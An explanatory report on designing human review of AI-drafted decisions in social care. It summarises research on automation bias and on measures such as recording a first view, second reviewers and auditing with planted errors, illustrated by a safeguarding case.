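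It is fair to hold a social worker responsible for reading what she signs, but much less fair to blame her alone for an error she had no means of finding, for example because the tool had deleted the recording or her manager had assigned her new cases in the time meant for checking. Training matters too, and 86% of the social workers in the Social Work England survey who had qualified in the previous five years had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

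Suppliers are the hardest to hold responsible. Mrs Allen has no contract with the company that made the tool, and the council's contract may limit what it can recover. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tell Scottish organisations to consider contractual liability before they adopt AI scribes. In the EU, under SCHUFA, a company whose score effectively decides a case may have to answer for it directly.

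The Pensions Regulator asks pension trustees for records that would make blame easier to assign. Mayer Brown reports that when AI significantly influences a decision, the trustees should be able to explain what the tool relied on, what checks people made, why they accepted or rejected the output, and who decided. A duty social worker has less time to keep such records than a pension scheme does, but may need them more if a family later asks why she accepted the tool's suggestion.

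## How to build a review that catches errors

The law requires meaningful human involvement, but each organisation decides how to design the review. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, mostly with doctors and paid online participants, and the results are mixed.

### Recording a view before seeing the AI suggestion

A review system can hide the AI suggestion until the reviewer has written down her own view. Mrs Allen's social worker would note her own level of concern about the money, and her reasons, before seeing the amber flag. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think a decision through when they might otherwise take a shortcut.

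Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 online participants in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI offered suggestions but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Under the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to reveal it. Under two plainer designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Some participants also worked without AI.

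| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. On meals that the AI got wrong, participants with forcing still did much worse than participants without AI. Forcing also made no difference to overall accuracy. When the AI was right, participants were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, according to a rough calculation from the averages. This suggests that forcing made people reject some good advice as well as some bad.

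Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the plainer designs. They also liked the forcing designs slightly less, although that difference could be due to chance. A clearer finding was that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A council that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that misleads them most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) quotes an expert who thinks professionals in health care or law may tolerate more friction than consumers do.

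Online volunteers choosing ingredients have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks like their own work. Social workers may therefore have less automation bias for forcing to correct, but expertise alone does not prevent it, since planted errors misled the doctors.

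People who judge a case before seeing the AI's suggestion may also abandon a correct judgement once they see it. For *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgement, only 43% were right. The figure for the second group at the same step was 34%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

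Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong verdict, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 settled on "medium". If probation officers responded to a wrong score in the same way, many of the judgements it influenced would look moderate and independent. The reviewer's first view should therefore stay in the record, and if she changes it, she should say which new fact persuaded her.

Newer results are no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. That task is much closer to a risk rating than choosing ingredients. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing can make automation bias worse.

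Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared 70 American doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first did about nine points better. However, the researchers did not plant errors, and the AI alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. The trial therefore mainly measured how well doctors used good advice, and gives little evidence of whether they would have resisted bad advice.

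The evidence is also mixed on who benefits. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, Buçinca and colleagues found a clear gain only among people who enjoy mental effort. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in this trait when they used AI to assess loans. An organisation therefore has little reason to select reviewers by personality.

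Recording a view before seeing the AI's suggestion is still worth doing in all four kinds of decision, because it takes a few minutes and lets the organisation measure how much the tool changes reviewers' minds. It fails if the reviewer types "no view yet" to reach the next screen, or if the notes she works from are an AI summary.

### Going back to the source

A reviewer who returns to the recording, the original records or the person can find facts that the AI suggestion left out. The Allegheny screeners could do this when a fault gave them the wrong scores. The main obstacle is the effort it takes reviewers to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022)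 accounts for such results by assuming that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit.

Software can make a summary quicker to check by linking each sentence to the moment in the recording it is based on. If "Unable to manage money" links to Mrs Allen saying "I can do it myself, but he's quicker", the social worker can find the mistake in seconds.

The links do not help her find omissions, such as the remark about the hot weather, because they exist only for what the tool kept. For a short conversation, she should listen to the whole recording. For a long one, she should play the passages that matter to the decision and some that the summary left out. She cannot make these checks if the supplier has deleted the recording, so the organisation should keep it at least until the deadline for a complaint or appeal has passed.

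### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations that the reviewer cannot check may only make a suggestion more persuasive. In the meal experiment, most people still followed wrong suggestions when they were given explanations, and also showing them the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The form of an explanation matters, sometimes in ways users would not expect. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format for doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested incomplete explanations, which leave people some of the reasoning to do. In tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network, these reduced reliance on wrong suggestions,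 but complete explanations worked better. A complete explanation lets people verify the answer in such tasks, but reviewers cannot use any explanation of the amber flag to verify that Mrs Allen's son is stealing.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In the trial where cues raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points, the doctors saw a statement of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, coloured according to the average rating by three different language models. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the design could not show which cue helped. In social care, though, if all three models read a transcript that says "can't" where Mrs Allen said "can", they may all rate the summary as accurate, and a green light would then discourage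 the social worker from playing the recording.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Many systems make it easier to accept a suggestion than to reject it, as Allegheny County's did by requiring reasons only for overrides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Asking reviewers for a written reason whether they accept or reject the suggestion removes the extra work of disagreeing.

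The reason also has to be testable by somebody else. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that every important decision should come with a statement of what would have changed it. "Agree, consistent with notes" would fit any file. "I agree because the son will not let her see her bank statements" is much better, because a manager can ask Mrs Allen whether it is true, and if it were not, the flag would lose its support.

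Lumbroso describes judges in Virginia whose departures from a risk score followed a racial pattern. The rules did not require them to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern was found only in a later statistical study. This example supports keeping better records, but it does not show that people who write reasons catch more errors. Reviewers may also use stock phrases or ask the tool to write the reasons. A manager would probably notice both by comparing a few of these reasons with the original evidence each month.

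### A second reviewer who forms a separate view

A second reviewer helps only if she catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose 100 AI suggestions are wrong and each reviewer would miss 40% of them working alone. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second misses 40% of the 40 errors that got past the first, so 16 remain. If she misses 90% of those 40 errors, 36 remain, and the second review has caught only four more.

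Independence depends more on what the reviewers see than on who they are. Two conscientious social workers who read the same summary will both miss a remark it left out. The second reviewer should therefore listen to the recording or speak to the person, and write down her view before she sees the AI suggestion or her colleague's conclusion. This is hard in a small team, where people discuss cases over lunch and may not want to contradict their manager.

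In forensic psychology, *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the assessor sees the most relevant evidence first and potentially biasing background later. Oberlader notes in *Bias is persistent* that scholars recommend this order for assessing criminal risk, although few studies have tested it.

The organisation also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. If either reviewer can overturn a suggestion alone, and each wrongly overturns 2% of correct ones, together they could overturn nearly 4%. If the more senior person always wins, the junior reviewer's work has no effect when the two disagree. It is usually better to get evidence that would settle the disagreement.

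An AI tool can be a second reader, but like a human one, it needs to work without seeing the first opinion. In a sample of 58 cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answer first, and in 3% when it had not. If a social worker pastes in her own assessment when asking for a second opinion, the AI may repeat it.

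### Training, time and the power to stop

Training alone seems to be a weak protection, as the Pakistani trial suggested. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* likewise says that awareness of one's own biases is not enough without a structured procedure. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which checks at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did.

Training is more likely to help if it covers the particular tool's faults and lets staff practise on cases with known answers. The wording of warnings may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three medical experiments comparing information about an AI's accuracy with information about its risk of error. They found that warnings about the risk of error could reduce how far people took on the AI's bias. A trainer could restate a supplier's "90% accurate" as "wrong in one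 case in ten".

A trained reviewer still needs time. If a team receives 40 AI-drafted assessments a week and a full review takes 45 minutes, reviewing them all would take 30 hours, which is most of a full-time job. If the manager sets aside only ten hours, the team can fully review 13 drafts, and someone has to decide what happens to the other 27. Bruno Bossola, chief technology officer of the software-security company Meterian, argues that an organisation in this position should narrow what the AI does until its staff can supervise it properly. He also wants each service to name a reviewer and a qualified person to cover absences.

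Many councils may struggle to build a review that catches errors. Bossola cites a 2025 Local Government Association survey in which 56% of responding councils said staff capability was a barrier to adopting AI, and 52% said staff capacity was. Only a third of councils replied.

The reviewer must also be able to delay a decision when the evidence does not support it. The software could give her a "need more information" button that stops the draft, and her manager could exclude held cases from speed targets. Otherwise she may be penalised for using her authority to stop a decision. A held case needs a deadline and someone responsible for it, because Mrs Allen gains nothing from a review that is never finished. There seem to be no good trials of protected time or authority, so the main argument for them is that the other measures take time.

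### Leaving AI out of part of the task

An organisation can also prevent some errors by withholding some AI suggestions from reviewers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the inaccurate ones. Hiding inaccurate predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present.

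The researchers also knew which predictions were inaccurate, whereas a real tool can only estimate this. A social-work tool that withheld its low-confidence predictions might still show a wrong, high-confidence prediction about Mrs Allen. Reviewers would also have to understand that a missing prediction did not mean there was nothing to worry about.

A simpler approach is to exclude some types of output. For instance, the tool could transcribe a capacity assessment but not produce inferences, scores or recommendations. Staff then lose any correct suggestions the tool would have made. The approach also fails if staff paste the transcript into a public chatbot because they have no time to write the reasoning themselves.

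### Why a low override rate proves little

Organisations often count overrides because the software records them automatically. Suppose reviewers consider 200 AI suggestions, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 176 | 14 | 190 |
| Overridden | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The reviewers agreed with 190 of the AI's 200 suggestions, or 95%, but they let through 14 of its 20 errors, or 70%. A perfect team would have had the same agreement rate if the tool had made only ten errors and the team had overridden exactly those. The agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that the tool works, though a supplier might present it as proof.

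A higher override rate would not prove the review was better, because the extra overrides might all replace correct suggestions. If a manager set a 10% override target, staff could meet it by changing ratings more or less at random.

RisCanvi estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates high risk go on to reoffend. They treat this as a sign that officials comply too readily. They may be right, but a prisoner who does not reoffend was not necessarily wrongly rated, so the 3.2% figure is as hard to interpret as the figure for VioGén.

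The share of wrong suggestions that reviewers catch and the share of right ones they overturn are much more useful. In the table, these are 30% and 2.2%. If reviewers record a first view, the organisation can also count how often they abandon it, as the medical experiments did, and how often a correct suggestion fixes a mistake in it. The organisation should compare these figures between groups of clients to detect selective adherence.

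### Auditing reviewers with known errors

To calculate the 30%, an auditor has to know which suggestions were wrong. She can find out by re-examining a random sample of finished cases, including those that reviewers accepted and those that the tool never flagged. For each case, she goes back to the source and writes down her own judgement before seeing what the tool or the reviewer concluded. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, she would need to examine about 200 cases to find 20 errors.

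Twenty errors is still a small number. If reviewers caught six of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. If they caught 30 of 100, the range would narrow to about 22% to 40%. Finding 100 errors by random sampling would take about 1,000 cases, which is more than most councils could manage.

The alternative is to plant errors in practice cases, as researchers did in the trials with doctors. Twenty reviewers could each work through 25 invented or thoroughly anonymised cases, five of which contain an error, giving 100 errors in 500 reviews. The cases without errors show how often reviewers overturn correct suggestions.

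Like the participants in those trials, reviewers may check more carefully than they would at work. Planting fewer errors would be more realistic but would require more cases. Where possible, the planted errors should be ones found in real audits, such as "can't" for "can" or a missing remark about the weather. Bossola suggests a smaller exercise, in which the person who covers for the usual reviewer gets a summary with a plausible omission and has to investigate it using the records available on that shift. This would also show whether the covering reviewer can open the recording and reach the supplier by phone.

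There are strong reasons to plant errors only in practice cases, even though live cases would be more realistic because reviewers would behave as they usually do. An error missed in a live case could hurt a real person. A supervisor could try to remove each error before anyone acted on it, but she might be off sick, or another agency might already have copied the false statement. The reviewer would also spend time on an invented problem while somebody else waited for help, and staff who knew that some warnings were fake might dismiss a real one as a test.

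Auditing finished cases avoids most of these dangers but creates other obligations. If the auditor finds that reviewers wrongly dismissed a concern about a child, she has to act on it at once, even if this spoils the statistics. She also reads sensitive records about people who do not expect it, so the organisation should limit what she sees and who receives the results. Staff should know that audits take place and how the scores are used. If a low score leads straight to discipline, reviewers may start overriding suggestions to look independent. It is more useful to ask first whether the people who missed errors had the recording and enough time to play it.

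### A full review of one safeguarding case

Suppose Mrs Allen's social worker had fully reviewed the draft from the home visit. The tool had written "Unable to manage money. Son has bank card", inferred that she "appears confused about money", flagged possible financial abuse as amber and recommended a referral. It had also listed "Carer visits missed" and "Poor appetite" without connecting them.

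| Step | What happens | What goes on the record |
|---|---|---|
| First view | On the evening of the visit, the social worker writes a short note before opening the draft | "Money: some concern, don't know who checks the card. Carer: how many visits missed? Eating: unsure." Time of entry |
| AI suggestion | She opens the draft and saves an unedited copy | The draft, the flag, and the name and version of the tool |
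| Source | She plays the whole recording | "Can't" should be "can". One muddle, in the spring. Always eats less in hot weather |
| Second view | A senior colleague hears the recording without seeing the draft, the flag or the first view | "Son answers for her twice. See her alone about the card. Missed visits are urgent." |
| New evidence | The next morning, the social worker rings the care agency. Two days later, she sees Mrs Allen alone | Agency log: four of the last ten Tuesday visits missed. Bank statements match the shopping receipts, and she wants her son to keep the card |
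| Decision | She refers the missed visits as soon as she has the log, and decides about the money after the second visit | Reasons, what would change them, and anything that nobody checked |
| Feedback | The safeguarding team reports what it found | Whether the referral was right, and which errors the tool made |

The reviewers disagreed at first about how much the bank card mattered, and the second visit settled it. The social worker's reason for not referring the son reads: "Withdrawals match receipts and she can see her statements. Would refer if she reported a payment she could not explain, or if he stopped her seeing the statements. Savings account not checked." A colleague who reads the file in six months can check each condition and will know that nobody has looked at the savings.

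The AI had flagged the wrong problem. The Tuesday carer cooks Mrs Allen's lunch, so missed visits could leave her hungry, which is reasonable cause to suspect neglect. If the social worker had only rejected the amber flag, she would have avoided a needless investigation of the son but might have missed the danger from the agency. She found that danger because she had asked about the carer in her own first note.

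The social worker corrects the sentence about confusion in the main record and keeps the tool's original draft separately, labelled as containing errors. Otherwise a later search could bring the sentence back. She also tells Mrs Allen what she is referring and why, and asks her what she would like to happen. Mrs Allen wants a different carer but does not want to lose the agency, and the social worker puts this in the referral in Mrs Allen's own words.

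The review might take two people about two hours, excluding the second visit. That would use up most of the 2.5 hours per assessment that Swindon reported saving. Spending that long would be excessive for every visit, but reasonable when a wrong decision could leave Mrs Allen without food or put her son under investigation.

None of these steps should delay help in an emergency. If Mrs Allen had said that her son hit her and was on his way back, the social worker would call 999 at once and then ring the council's safeguarding team. She would not open the draft or wait for a second reviewer, and would need to record only what she saw and heard, whom she told and when. Any drastic step, such as moving Mrs Allen against her will, would still need its own legal authority.

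In less urgent cases too, any member of staff can make a referral on her own suspicion at any point in the review, whatever the tool's rating. The review may delay a recommendation to close a case or reduce someone's protection, but not a call for help. A manager should read each emergency referral by the next working day, to correct the record and make sure the person is safe. She should also track the number of emergency referrals, because a sudden rise could mean that staff are using them to avoid reviews they have no time to do.
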